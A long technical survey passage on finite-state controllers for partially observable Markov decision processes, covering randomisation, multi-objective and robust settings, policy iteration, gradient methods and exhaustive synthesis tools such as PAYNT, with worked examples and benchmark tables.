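The averaging argument also applies to a single toss at the start, even under a memory budget. The toss selects one of several deterministic controllers that all fit the budget, so a designer with one objective can use the best of them instead. In the two-state problem, tossing once between "A for ever" and "B for ever" still gives −9. A single toss is therefore the easiest kind of chance to explain but doesn't help with a single objective. Fresh draws during the run can help, but they leave individual actions without a reason.

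Randour gives an example in which such draws replace memory completely. The controller repeatedly goes from a central position to either a or b and back, and it has to visit both infinitely often. A deterministic controller has to remember where it went last, which takes one bit, or two nodes. A memoryless controller that chooses each place with some positive probability succeeds with probability 1.

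The coin does better here than in the two-state problem, where it recovered only half of the difference between −9 and 9. This is because the goal of visiting a place infinitely often allows any delay, whereas every mistake lowers a discounted reward. A fair coin will miss b for ten rounds in a row about once in a thousand tries, while an alternating controller never misses it twice in a row.

In *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) consider only deterministic policies for maximising the probability that a system stays safe for ever, because randomisation can't improve on the best of these. They also prove that if any policy keeps the system safe with a probability above a given threshold, a finite-state controller does too.

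Neither result limits the number of nodes. Suppose an agent has to choose A and then B, receives the same observation both times, and falls into a trap if it makes a mistake. A deterministic controller with one node always ends up in the trap. A one-node controller that chooses by flipping a fair coin avoids it with probability ¼, and a deterministic controller with two nodes avoids it every time. Randomising doesn't improve safety if the controller can have enough nodes, but it may help if the controller has too few.

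### Three places for chance

A controller can choose its initial node, its actions or its next nodes at random. Bork and colleagues' definition, given at the start, allows randomness only in the choice of actions.

Game theorists distinguish two forms of randomised policy: a mixed policy draws a complete deterministic policy once, before the run begins, while a behavioural policy draws a new action at each step. According to Kuhn's theorem, the two are equally powerful if the agent never forgets what it has observed and done. But the theorem relies on unlimited memory and on draws from infinitely many policies, so it does not apply to finite controllers.

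Main and Randour (2022), in *Different strokes in randomised strategies*, show that the equivalence fails even with one state and two actions, a and b. A one-node controller that chooses between them by a fair coin toss at every step produces any given sequence of k actions with probability 1/2ᵏ, so any given infinite sequence has probability zero. If a controller randomises only its choice of initial node, each starting node leads to one fixed sequence. There are finitely many starting nodes, so at least one sequence has positive probability. Such a controller therefore can't reproduce the behaviour of the coin-tossing one, however many nodes it has.

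The other direction of the theorem still holds. A controller with random actions can always reproduce the effect of an initial draw if its node updates can depend on its own actions, but it may need exponentially more nodes.

A controller that makes one random draw at the start can be far smaller than one that draws at every step, as well as easier to explain. Suppose a controller draws a secret number from 1 to n at the start. The environment then leads it through numbered rooms in random order. In each room it has to answer whether the room's number is its own, and in a final room it has to name its number. This takes n nodes, one for each possible number. A controller with a fixed initial node and random actions has no secret number, so it has to keep track of the numbers it has already denied to avoid naming one of them later. It needs a separate node for each of the 2ⁿ − 1 possible sets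 of remaining numbers. For n = 10, that makes 1,023 nodes instead of 10.

The table shows what the different combinations can do.

| Where chance enters | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | The same history always leads to the same action |
| Initial node only | One draw among finitely many deterministic controllers |
| Action only | A fresh draw at every step |
| Initial node and action | An action that always remains possible but may never happen |
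| Next node only | Fresh draws at every step except the first |
| Next node, and also initial node or action | Everything that a finite randomised controller can do |

In the first four rows, each combination can produce every behaviour that the ones above it can, and more. A controller that randomises only the next node can produce some behaviours that none of these four can, but it can't randomise its first action.

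Randomising both the initial node and the actions is the least intuitive combination. Suppose a controller tosses a coin at the start. On heads, it tosses again at every step to choose between a and b, and on tails it always chooses b. For an observer who doesn't know the result of the first toss, the probability that the next action is a starts at 1/4 and falls to 1/6 after one b and 1/10 after two, but it never reaches zero. Yet the probability that a never happens is 1/2. Random actions alone can't produce this. With finitely many nodes, there is a smallest positive probability of choosing a, so if a is possible at every step, it eventually happens with probability 1.

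### Several objectives or several models

The argument that some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any randomised one assumes a single objective, and it can fail when there are two. Suppose a controller chooses once between going to a and going to b, and must reach each with probability at least one half. A deterministic controller always reaches one and never the other, but one that flips a fair coin meets both requirements.

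*Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (Main and Randour, 2025) describes a more realistic case. A commuter can take the train, which is often delayed because of a strike, or cycle, which always takes the same time. The commuter wants a probability above 90 per cent of reaching work within 40 minutes, and an average journey of less than 27 minutes. Always waiting for the train gives a short average journey but makes the commuter late too often. Trying the train twice and then cycling is more reliable but slower. No deterministic policy meets both requirements.

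A random choice between these two policies does meet them, because both quantities are averages. Suppose, with made-up figures, that waiting for the train gets the commuter to work on time in 86 per cent of cases and takes 25 minutes on average, while the other policy gives 100 per cent and 28 minutes. A commuter who tosses a fair coin before leaving home will be on time in 93 per cent of cases and take 26.5 minutes on average.

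With several objectives, it is enough to choose a deterministic policy at random at the start, although this never helps with a single objective. Main and Randour prove that, in fully observed processes where all expected payoffs are finite, a random choice among at most d + 1 deterministic policies can achieve any achievable combination of expected payoffs for d objectives. For many common objectives, these policies need only finite memory. A designer can then explain each of the few controllers separately and give its probability of being used.

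The coin is still hard to justify to someone affected by a single run. On any given morning, the commuter follows a policy that fails one of the two requirements, and only the average over many mornings meets both. The commuter can get the same averages without chance by alternating the two policies, but must remember which one was used the day before. A patient who is treated only once cannot alternate.

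Designers can also avoid chance by ranking their objectives. Main and Randour show that if reliability comes first and speed only breaks ties between equally reliable policies, some deterministic policy is at least as good as any randomised one. Designers who want a compromise between objectives without using chance must look for the best deterministic trade-offs, as *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* does. That search is NP-complete even for two objectives and memoryless policies in a fully observed process.

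Chance can also help when the designer doesn't know which model is right. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, give the example of experts who disagree about how to model the conservation of an endangered bird. Each expert's opinion becomes a separate POMDP, with the same states, actions and observations. The goal is one policy π whose value is as high as possible in the worst of the n models:

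maximise over π: min { V₁(π), …, Vₙ(π) }

Suppose the agent chooses only once, between A and B. In the first expert's model, A has a reward of 1 and B has a reward of −1, and in the second expert's model the rewards are reversed. Either deterministic choice has a worst-case reward of −1, whereas choosing with a fair coin has an expected reward of 0 in both models. Over longer runs the agent may be able to learn which model is right, but this doesn't remove the need for chance in general. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), optimal policies for several possible environments need both the history and randomisation, even if the agent can see the state.

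These policies are also harder to compute. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks with a fixed number of steps. For a single POMDP, many problems of finding a good finite-state controller are NP-complete. With several models, they become as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, which is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

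The coin improves the worst case only if the worst case is measured by expected payoff. The calculation assumes that the true model is fixed before the toss, so the expected payoff is 0 whichever expert is right. But an individual run can still have a payoff of −1, so the coin doesn't help a designer who wants a guarantee for each run.

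## How is a controller improved step by step?

One way to compute a controller is to start with any controller, work out its exact value and use the result to find a change that improves it. These methods differ mainly in whether they can add nodes. Adding nodes lets the controller get as close to optimal as the designer likes, but often makes it far too large to read. Methods that can't add nodes keep the controller small, but the search can stop at one that is much worse than the best of its size.

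The two-state problem from the last section is small enough to try most of these methods by hand. Action A is right in state 1, and action B is right in state 2. The right action earns a reward of 1 and leads to the other state, while the wrong one earns −1 and leaves the state unchanged. The discount factor is 0.9.

### Adding and pruning nodes

Hansen's 1998 policy iteration algorithm works on deterministic Moore controllers. It begins each round by evaluating the current controller. The single node of "A for ever" has a value of −8 in state 1 and −10 in state 2.

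The algorithm then looks for better nodes. A possible new node consists of an action a and, for each observation z, a link to an existing node. Its value in each state is what the agent would get by taking that action once and then following the old controller from the node linked to the observation it receives.

A calculation called the dynamic-programming update finds the candidates that have the highest value for at least one belief and discards the rest. The algorithm compares each remaining candidate with the current nodes:

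- If a node already has the same action and links, that node stays as it is.
- If the candidate is at least as good as some node in every state, that node takes over the candidate's action and links.
- Otherwise the candidate becomes a new node.

Finally, the algorithm prunes every old node that matches none of the remaining candidates, unless a node that stays in the controller leads to it.

Starting from "A for ever", the first round has two candidates, because there is one observation and one node to link to. "A, then node 1" duplicates node 1. "B, then node 1" has value −1 + 0.9 · (−8) = −8.2 in state 1 and 1 + 0.9 · (−8) = −6.2 in state 2. It becomes node 2 because it is much better than node 1 in state 2, though slightly worse in state 1. The second round has four candidates.

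| Candidate | Value in state 1 | Value in state 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then node 1 | −8 | −10 | Discarded |
| A, then node 2 | −4.58 | −6.58 | Replaces node 1 |
| B, then node 1 | −8.2 | −6.2 | Same as node 2, which stays |
| B, then node 2 | −8.38 | −6.38 | Discarded |

Node 1 now leads to node 2, which already leads back to node 1. This is the alternating controller, with a value of 9. A third round changes nothing, which proves the controller is optimal.

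Hansen proves that every round makes a suboptimal controller better for some belief and worse for none. Even if no finite controller is optimal, the algorithm comes within any chosen distance ε of the optimum after finitely many rounds. It stops when an update changes the value of every belief by at most ε(1 − β)/β.

The designer can therefore choose the accuracy but not the size. With |A| actions, |Z| observations and |N| nodes, there are |A| · |N|^|Z| possible new nodes. *Controller Abstractions* uses a version of the baby problem in which the caregiver can also sing, where a controller with two nodes has 3 · 2² = 12 possible new nodes. Most are useless, but in larger problems too many remain. Hansen started with a single node on a maze with 20 states, 6 actions and 8 observations. The first round produced 5 nodes in a fraction of a second, and the second produced 172 in two minutes. The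 third had about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ possible new nodes, and Hansen stopped it after 20 hours.

The number of states does not predict this growth well. Hansen tested the algorithm on nine problems with about nine states on average. For five of them, it quickly found small optimal controllers. On the other four, it produced hundreds of nodes without reaching an optimum. It was still much faster than value iteration, the standard method at the time, which improves a value function without evaluating a controller. On an aircraft identification problem, the algorithm took about 3 hours to reach an accuracy that took value iteration 76 hours.

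The update looks for the best action at every possible belief, so many of the nodes are for beliefs that the agent may never hold. On a small grid problem called Cheese, policy iteration ended with 14 nodes, although 5 are enough if every starting state is equally likely. Hansen therefore proposed a variant that searches forward from the starting belief and adds a node only if it raises the value there. On the 20-state maze, this variant found a 96-node controller with a value of 52.2, whereas the 172-node controller had a value of 34.3. Like policy iteration, the variant can get as close to the optimum as desired, but only for the chosen starting belief, and on the maze it ran out of memory before it could do so.

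### Choosing the size in advance

In *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* (1999), Meuleau, Kim and colleagues fixed the number of nodes and looked for the best controller of that size. This problem is NP-hard for deterministic controllers. Their exact method, branch and bound, builds controllers piece by piece and skips groups that can't contain the best one.

The algorithm first assigns an action to every node, then chooses the starting node, and then fills in the links. For each partly built controller, it computes an upper bound by assuming that the agent can see the state when it makes the remaining choices. Seeing the state can't lower the best achievable value, so no completion of the controller can exceed this bound. If the algorithm has already found a complete controller with a value above the bound, it skips all completions of the partly built one.

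In the two-state problem with two nodes, for example, a controller with action A in both nodes has an upper bound of −9, regardless of its links. Once the search has found the alternating controller, it can skip all such controllers. The order of the choices matters because, until the nodes have actions, the bound is the value of acting with full knowledge of the state, which rules nothing out. The algorithm also avoids checking the same controller under different node numberings, of which there can be up to 24 with four nodes.

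Branch and bound is guaranteed to find the best deterministic controller of the chosen size, but its running time can grow exponentially with the number of choices. Meuleau and colleagues tested it on mazes that require a four-node controller. It solved one with almost 1,000 states in under six hours, and the running time grew almost in proportion to the number of states. The method therefore suits large problems with simple solutions.

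Their other method is gradient ascent, which allows random actions and links. It computes how the value would respond to a small change in each probability, then shifts all the probabilities in the direction that raises the value fastest. It guarantees only a local optimum, a controller that no small change can improve. The two methods were compared on a task of carrying loads between two places, which a two-node controller can solve optimally. Branch and bound was clearly faster, and gradient ascent became numerically unstable as the number of states grew.

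The designer still has to decide how many nodes to allow, and the smallest sufficient number may not be the best choice for a search that can get stuck. In *My Brain is Full*, Lusena, Li and colleagues (1999) ran several such searches on ten POMDPs, 100 times each. The searches were more likely to find an optimal policy when they were allowed more memory than such a policy needs. A controller found this way may therefore have more nodes than its behaviour requires.

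### Improving one node at a time

Hansen's algorithm can replace a node only with a single candidate that is at least as good in every state. *Bounded Finite State Controllers* (Poupart and Boutilier, 2003) made replacement easier by allowing random links. Suppose one node is worth 4 in both states. A second node is worth 10 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, and a third is worth 0 in state 1 and 10 in state 2. Neither of these is better than the first node in both states, but a fair coin toss between them is worth 5 in both. The algorithm can delete the first node and replace every link to it with the coin toss, which makes the controller smaller and better but also random.

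Their method, bounded policy iteration, uses such mixtures to improve a controller without adding nodes. It takes one node n at a time and looks for a mixture of candidates that beats it by the largest possible margin ε in every state. The unknowns are x(a), the probability of choosing action a, and x(a, z, n′), the probability of choosing a and then moving to n′ if the observation is z. The method solves this linear programme:

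maximise ε, subject to

V(s, n) + ε ≤ Σₐ [ x(a) · R(s, a) + β · Σₛ′ Σ_z Σₙ′ P(s′ | s, a) · O(z | s′, a) · x(a, z, n′) · V(s′, n′) ] for every s

Σₐ x(a) = 1

Σₙ′ x(a, z, n′) = x(a) for every a and z

All the x's must be at least 0. The V's are known numbers from the latest evaluation, so no unknown multiplies another, and standard software can solve the programme quickly. For the 172-node controller in Hansen's maze, the programme would have 8,263 unknowns, compared with 4.6 × 10¹⁸ candidate nodes. If ε is positive, the new probabilities replace node n's old ones. After going through the nodes, the method evaluates the controller again.

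The number of nodes stays the same and the value never falls for any belief. But the method can stop very early, as Amato, Bernstein and Zilberstein (2006), in *Solving POMDPs Using Quadratically Constrained Linear Programs*, show with the two-state problem. Start again from "A for ever", and let p be the new probability of choosing A. The constraints become

ε ≤ −0.2 · (1 − p) in state 1

ε ≤ 3.8 · (1 − p) in state 2

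Any chance of choosing B lowers the value in state 1, so the best solution is p = 1 with ε = 0, and the controller stays the same. Yet tossing a fair coin at every step has a value of 0 in both states, an improvement of 8 in state 1 and 10 in state 2. The programme does not find this improvement because it uses the old values for everything after the next step, so it calculates the effect of tossing the coin once and then choosing A for ever.

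When the method is stuck, Poupart and Boutilier add a node. Solving the linear programme at that point also yields a belief at which no candidate is better than the current node. In this example, any belief that gives state 1 a probability of at least 95 per cent qualifies. The method then looks one step ahead from that belief. Action A leads to state 2 for certain, where "B, then node 1" is worth −6.2 instead of −10, so the method adds "B, then node 1" as node 2. The linear programme can now link node 1 to node 2, which raises node 1's value by 3.42 in both states and produces the alternating controller. If looking ahead finds no improvement, the controller is already optimal for the beliefs at which it was stuck.

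This escape helps with tasks in which only a whole sequence of actions improves the result. In one test, Poupart and Boutilier used a system that asks users questions to find out what they want. Each question carries a penalty and reveals little by itself, so a method that makes only small changes may settle on a policy of asking nothing. Bounded policy iteration with the escape consistently found the optimal policy, while gradient ascent got stuck.

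Like Hansen's original algorithm, bounded policy iteration tries to improve the controller for every belief. *Optimizing fixed-size stochastic controllers for POMDPs and decentralized POMDPs* (Amato, Bernstein and Zilberstein, 2009) describes a later version that gives more weight to the states and nodes the controller visits often, and accepts small losses elsewhere. This makes changes easier to find, but they may lower the controller's value at the start.

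The controllers may also be less random than the method allows. Hansen (2008), in *Sparse Stochastic Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs*, observes that a node often has very few nonzero probabilities, and that this number does not grow with the size of the controller, so a reader may have only a few random choices to follow at each node.

### Optimising all nodes together

Amato and colleagues avoid the mistake in the two-state example by treating the values as unknowns too. With b as the starting belief, γ(a | n) as the probability of action a in node n, and δ(n′ | n, a, z) as the probability of moving to n′, the problem is:

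maximise Σₛ b(s) · V(s, n₀), subject to

V(s, n) = Σₐ γ(a | n) · [ R(s, a) + β · Σₛ′ Σ_z Σₙ′ P(s′ | s, a) · O(z | s′, a) · δ(n′ | n, a, z) · V(s′, n′) ] for every s and n

γ and δ must also be valid probabilities. The constraints are the usual equations for evaluating a controller, so any change in the probabilities immediately changes all the values, including those in the distant future. For a single node in the two-state problem, they reduce the objective to −9(2p − 1)², as in the last section. Moving away from p = 1 raises this value straight away, and the only peak is the fair coin at p = ½.

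The designer sets the number of nodes, and a global optimum of the programme gives the best randomised controller of that size for the starting belief. But the programme now contains products of unknowns, so it can have many local optima. The general-purpose solver that Amato and colleagues used guarantees only a local optimum.

They compared the nonlinear programme with bounded policy iteration, without the escape, by running both from the same ten random controllers at each size. One test problem was a robot in a hallway, with 57 states and very noisy sensors and movements. At every size from 1 to 10 nodes, the nonlinear programme's average value was more than twice that of bounded policy iteration. With 10 nodes, it took about nine minutes, compared with four for bounded policy iteration. Poupart and Boutilier had used bounded policy iteration with the escape and reported a value of 0.51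 for a 1,500-node controller after 69 hours. The nonlinear programme reached a value about 65 per cent higher with 10 nodes. Part of this advantage comes from optimising for one starting belief, which bounded policy iteration does not do.

The other test was a machine maintenance problem with 256 states. The differences were smaller, but the best 4-node controller from the nonlinear programme still beat the best 10-node controller from bounded policy iteration. Meuleau and colleagues' gradient ascent did much worse here. Its best 6-node controller had a value more than 40 per cent lower, and it could not improve larger controllers within eight hours.

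Toussaint and colleagues instead use expectation-maximisation to improve controllers of a fixed size. They rescale the rewards and treat them as probabilities of success. The algorithm works out which actions and node changes are likely in successful runs, makes these more probable, and repeats. The controller's value rises at each step, but again only towards a local optimum.

### Following the gradient

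Gradient methods also keep the number of nodes fixed. Aberdeen and Baxter (2002), in *Scaling Internal-State Policy-Gradient Methods for POMDPs*, applied them to larger problems, with the average reward per step as the objective. Each probability in their controllers comes from adjustable numbers θ through the softmax function:

probability of action a = exp(θₐ) ÷ Σₐ′ exp(θₐ′)

The results are always valid probabilities, so the algorithm can change the θ's freely. But every action keeps a probability above zero, so a designer who wants a deterministic controller has to round the probabilities and then recompute the value.

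If a model is available, the algorithm can compute the gradient from the induced Markov chain. An exact calculation is slow because it requires inverting a matrix with one row for each state-node pair. Aberdeen and Baxter replaced the inversion with a series of simple multiplications. On a robot navigation problem with 1,045 pairs, this took 11 per cent as long as the exact calculation, and the gradient's direction was off by less than half a degree. The method also matched a hand-designed policy on a factory problem with two robots and 21,632 states, though that task needs no memory. Without a model, the algorithm can estimate the gradient from simulated runs, which is much slower.

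Gradient methods have particular trouble learning to use memory. If a two-node controller for the two-state problem starts by choosing all its actions and links by fair coin tosses, both nodes behave the same way. It then makes no difference which node the controller moves to, so the gradient for the links is exactly zero. The gradient for the actions is also zero, because a small bias in either node doesn't help while the links are random. The search stays at a value of 0, although two nodes are enough to reach 9.

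Aberdeen and Baxter proved a general version of this result for the links. To address the problem, they give the controller many nodes but let each node lead to only a few others, chosen at random before training. Different histories then tend to end in different nodes, so the algorithm can learn which histories matter.

They tested this remedy on a problem called Heaven/Hell, in which the agent has to visit a signpost, remember which way it points, and later turn left or right at a junction. Three nodes are enough in theory, but the remedy makes the controller much larger, and they used 20. When every node could lead to every other, all the runs failed. When each node had only three possible next nodes, the version with a model averaged 9.0 rewards per 100 steps over ten runs, close to the maximum of 9.1, and took about half a minute to get more than halfway to that maximum. The version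 that learned from simulation averaged 6.5 and took about three hours on a cluster of 94 processors.

*Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (van Zuijlen and Antunes, 2025) instead improves a deterministic policy directly, for tasks with a fixed number of steps. The policy chooses each action from the current observation and the time step, so as a controller it has one node per time step. In a fully observed problem, an algorithm can improve the actions for all time steps at once. Under partial observability, a new action at step 3 changes which states are likely behind each observation at step 4, so simultaneous improvements may conflict. The algorithm therefore changes one time step, updates the calculation for the next one, and sweeps forwards and backwards through the task. The policy's value never falls, and the search ends when no change at a single time step would raise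 it. More memory can be added by treating it as part of the state.

### Improving against the worst model

All these methods assume that the designer knows the right model, or can at least simulate it. Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, extend gradient ascent to sets of possible models, where the aim is the highest worst-case value. Their algorithm works as follows:

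1. Solve a small sample of the models to estimate how many nodes are needed, and set up a randomised controller of that size.
2. Find the model in which the current controller has its lowest value.
3. Take ten gradient steps that improve the controller in that model.
4. Return to step 2 until time runs out, and keep the controller with the best worst-case value.

Checking every model separately in step 2 would be slow, so Galesloot and colleagues use a verification tool called PAYNT, which saves work because many of the models behave alike in most states. This let them handle sets of more than 130,000 models.

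In the introductory example, a robot has to cross a grid with an obstacle in one of three positions, while wind pushes it off course. It can detect only whether the obstacle is in its current row. A controller designed for one position hits the obstacle at least once on average when the obstacle is in one of the other positions. The robust controller, designed for all three positions, has two nodes, and its worst-case value corresponds to a collision probability of at most 2 per cent.

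The algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best controller or to improve steadily, because a step that helps in the current worst model can reduce performance in another. It does report the exact worst-case value of the controller it returns.

Galesloot and colleagues compared the robust method with four alternatives on six problems, with an hour for each run. Each alternative used either ordinary gradient ascent or SAYNT, a solver that computes controllers for a single POMDP. With each solver, they either solved the models separately and kept the most robust controller, or merged the models into one POMDP that picks a model at random. The full sets of models were too large for these alternatives, so they were run on random samples of ten models. The table gives worst-case values over the full set, relative to the robust method trained on all the models. Higher is better, and 1 means as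 good as that method.

| Problem | Models | Best alternative (ten models) | Robust method (ten models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles (10,2) | 81 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Network | 140 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Avoid | 1,600 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| Rover | about 6,000 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Obstacles (8,5) | about 12,000 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| DPM | about 131,000 | 0.64 | 0.91 |

When both learned from the same ten models, the robust method beat the best alternative on five of the six problems, but the difference was large only on DPM and Avoid. Training on the full set helped most on the three problems with the most models. On Avoid, it gave a worse result than training on ten models. Avoid has 13,000 states, which makes each gradient step slow, so one hour may have been too short.

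Choosing the worst model also matters more in large sets. When Galesloot and colleagues had the algorithm pick a random model each time, it did almost as well on Network, but its results on DPM were much worse and fluctuated widely. Hudák and colleagues report that they outperformed existing solvers on problems with large state spaces by training a recurrent neural network on such a set of models and then extracting a controller from the network.

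## How can a program search for the smallest good controller?

The methods in the last section start from one controller and improve it, and many of them can get stuck far from the best one. A designer who wants a readable controller can instead fix a small number of nodes, search the controllers of that size, and allow another node only if none of them is good enough. If each search is exhaustive, the first controller that is good enough is also the smallest. Programs can now do this for some problems with thousands of states, as long as a few nodes are enough.

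### What makes the search hard

Without a limit on memory, no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP, whether some policy reaches a given value. Bovy and colleagues credit Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon (2003) with proving this for discounted rewards over an unlimited future. Hansen's algorithm can still come as close to the optimum as desired, so when rewards are discounted, the difficulty arises only if the given value is exactly the optimum.

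The search is harder for tasks without a discount. Suppose the goal is to reach an exit with a probability above one half. A program can try every controller with one node, then every one with two, and so on. If any policy succeeds, some finite controller does too, and the program will eventually find it. But if no policy succeeds, the program runs for ever, and no program can recognise every such case.

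In general, nobody can tell how many nodes to allow in a controller. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) concludes that controller search is brittle in practice, and instead proposes policies based on beliefs, with a guaranteed lower bound on their success. Finite controllers are enough for the safety thresholds of Chakraborty and colleagues, but how many nodes to allow is uncertain there too.

Fixing the number of nodes makes the search finite but not easy. A deterministic Mealy controller has one table entry for each combination of node and observation, and each entry holds an action and a next node. With k nodes, the number of possible controllers is

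(|A| · k)^(|Z| · k)

With four actions and six observations, there are 4,096 controllers with one node, about 69 billion with two and about 2.7 × 10¹⁹ with three.

Michael Littman showed that finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is NP-hard, and Meuleau and colleagues extended the result to any fixed number of nodes. They treated each state-node pair as one state of a larger POMDP, in which the controller is a memoryless policy.

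*Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2022) states that, for randomised controllers, the problem is complete for the existential theory of the reals. This class of problems about polynomial equations and inequalities contains NP and may be larger. The extra difficulty arises because the best probabilities may be irrational, so no finite list of candidates is sure to include them.

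More memory can sometimes make the search easier. Bovy and colleagues found that the problem generally moves from NP-complete to this harder class when there are several possible environments instead of one. Their controllers can also use the step number, so with one environment they gain nothing from choosing actions at random. In the two-state problem, for instance, a single node can choose A on odd steps and B on even ones.

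As an exception, the problem is only NP-complete if the agent receives no useful observations and the controller has at least as many nodes as there are environments. For n environments, some optimal policy makes a single random draw among at most n fixed sequences of actions, and n nodes are enough to remember which sequence it drew. If the guaranteed ratio of nodes to environments is any lower, even 99 per cent, the problem is in the harder class again. When observations are informative, one node per environment no longer makes the problem easier, because the agent may need all its nodes to remember what it has observed. Whether a higher ratio would help is an open question.

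### Turning choices into unknowns

One way to search for a randomised controller is to treat each of its probabilities as an unknown, which *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* calls a parameter. Running the controller in the POMDP then gives a parametric Markov chain, an induced Markov chain whose transition probabilities are formulas instead of numbers.

Suppose a two-node controller is in node 1 and has just received observation z. It can choose action a, whose two outcomes have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, or action b, whose two outcomes have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. The controller chooses a with probability p, stays in node 1 after a with probability q, and stays there after b with probability r. There are eight possible transitions, and the probability of each is the product of the probabilities along its path.

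| Action and outcome | Stay in node 1 | Move to node 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a, likelier outcome | 0.6 · p · q | 0.6 · p · (1 − q) |
| a, other outcome | 0.4 · p · q | 0.4 · p · (1 − q) |
| b, likelier outcome | 0.7 · (1 − p) · r | 0.7 · (1 − p) · (1 − r) |
| b, other outcome | 0.3 · (1 − p) · r | 0.3 · (1 − p) · (1 − r) |

The eight formulas add up to 1 whatever the values of p, q and r. If all three are 0.5, the first formula gives 0.6 · 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.15. If another state also produces the observation z, its transitions contain the same p, q and r, because the controller cannot tell the two states apart.

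Each choice of values corresponds to exactly one controller of that size, so existing software for parametric Markov chains can search for controllers. It can look for values for which the controller meets a threshold, try to prove that there are none, or compute the controller's value as a formula. The expression −9(2p − 1)² for the two-state problem is such a formula, but the formulas for larger problems soon become useless to a reader. For a network problem with 2,729 states, even a memoryless controller led to formulas with about a million terms.

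Adding nodes quickly slows the search because the number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. In one test problem, a grid with 17 states, a controller has 3 parameters with one node, 15 with two and 255 with eight. The lowest possible expected cost is about 4.13. With two nodes, both search methods found a controller with an expected cost of at most 4.15 in about ten seconds. With eight nodes, one method took about 12 minutes and the other did not succeed within the half-hour limit, even though any two-node controller can be turned into an eight-node one by adding six unused nodes.

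The same software came close to establishing the smallest adequate controller size for the task of carrying loads between two places. It found a memoryless (one-node) controller with an expected cost of at most 82.5 and proved that no memoryless controller can have a cost below 82. With two nodes, it reached a cost of 10.6 in nine seconds, and it proved in about a second that even eight nodes cannot bring the cost below 10.5. One node is therefore far too few, and using up to eight nodes instead of two can lower the cost by at most 0.1.

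These searches usually keep every probability above zero. This restriction never prevents them from beating a threshold that some controller of the same size can beat, but it leaves every action possible in every node, which makes the controller harder to follow. The paper also proposes searching for whole regions of parameter values in which every controller meets the specification. A designer could then replace a probability such as 0.4873 with 0.5 without checking the controller again, as long as the result stays inside the region.

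### Bounding a whole family at once

PAYNT, a program from universities in Brno, Aachen and Nijmegen, searches for deterministic controllers. It treats all controllers of a given size as one family. To avoid testing them one by one, it builds a relaxed model in which the choice of action and next node may also depend on the hidden state. A model checker can solve this fully observed model quickly, and no controller in the family can do better than its solution. Meuleau and colleagues' branch and bound uses a similar bound while it fills in a controller piece by piece. PAYNT starts with the whole family and cuts it up:

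- If the bound is no better than the best controller found so far, PAYNT discards the family.
- If the relaxed solution makes the same choice in all states that look alike, it is a real controller, and the best in the family.
- Otherwise, PAYNT picks the conflict between choices that seems to affect the value most. It splits the family into controllers that make one of the conflicting choices, controllers that make the other, and the rest.

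The two-state problem is small enough to do this by hand. With one node, the family has two controllers, "always A" and "always B". The relaxed model chooses A in state 1 and B in state 2, so it is always right and has a value of 10. But the two states look alike, so a real controller cannot choose by state. Splitting the family gives two single controllers, each with a value of −9. The bound of 10 is higher than this, so a larger controller might do better, and the next step is to add a node.

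Two nodes allow 16 controllers, many of which differ only in how the nodes are numbered. To avoid such duplicates, PAYNT removes one of the conflicting actions from each node. This leaves A in node 1 and B in node 2, so only four controllers remain, which differ in their links. In the relaxed model, a run from state 1 is now worth 10. A run from state 2 starts with a mistake, because node 1 can only choose A, and is worth −1 + 0.9 · 10 = 8. The average is 9. The relaxed solution alternates between the two nodes regardless of the state, so it is a real controller, the same alternating one as before. Since 9 is an upper bound for all four controllers, none of the other three is better.

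PAYNT can add memory for only some observations. In one example from Andriushchenko and colleagues, an agent starts at a random position in a slippery maze with 11 positions. Two positions look alike, but the agent should go right in one and left in the other, so no memoryless controller reaches the goal from every position. PAYNT adds a second node for that observation, finds a similar conflict between up and down at another observation, and adds memory there too. The resulting controller takes about 7.2 steps on average, and more memory would not improve it. Both nodes do the same thing for all other observations, which saves table entries and shows a reader which observations require memory.

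PAYNT can also learn from failures by using one failed candidate to rule out others. *An Oracle-Guided Approach to Constrained Policy Synthesis Under Uncertainty* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a power manager for a device that stores incoming requests in a queue. Suppose a candidate with room for only one request loses too many of them. If the model checker shows that the short queue alone is enough to cause this, even at full power, PAYNT can discard every candidate with that queue. On a refuelling problem with about 10⁴¹ candidates, splitting alone took 76,000 rounds and 104 seconds. Adding two rounds of learning from failures cut this to 61 rounds and less than a second.

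Generalising from a failure can take a lot of computation. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* avoids that step by closely integrating the model checker with a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical constraints. On a few hundred test problems, this approach was competitive with the best methods for various special cases.

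PAYNT can prove that a controller is the smallest only if it searches all smaller sizes completely. In the 2022 experiments, it mostly limited its search to controllers that resemble the relaxed solution, because a complete search was too slow on problems with many observations. PAYNT can also discard the best controller if it removes duplicates for several observations. With these shortcuts, a failed search for a two-node controller does not prove that the task needs three nodes.

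### How small the controllers turn out to be

In one case in the 2025 paper, PAYNT did establish the smallest size. An agent in a maze has to reach a goal and avoid two traps. It must also average at least 10 visits to cells with coins and fewer than 7 to dangerous cells. These requirements conflict, since collecting coins keeps the agent away from the goal.

| Nodes | Possible controllers | Best probability of reaching the goal | Search |
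|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | not given | no controller meets the requirements | proof within 1 second |
| 3 | 4.1 × 10¹¹ | 0.943 | found in 42 seconds, proved best in 2.5 minutes |
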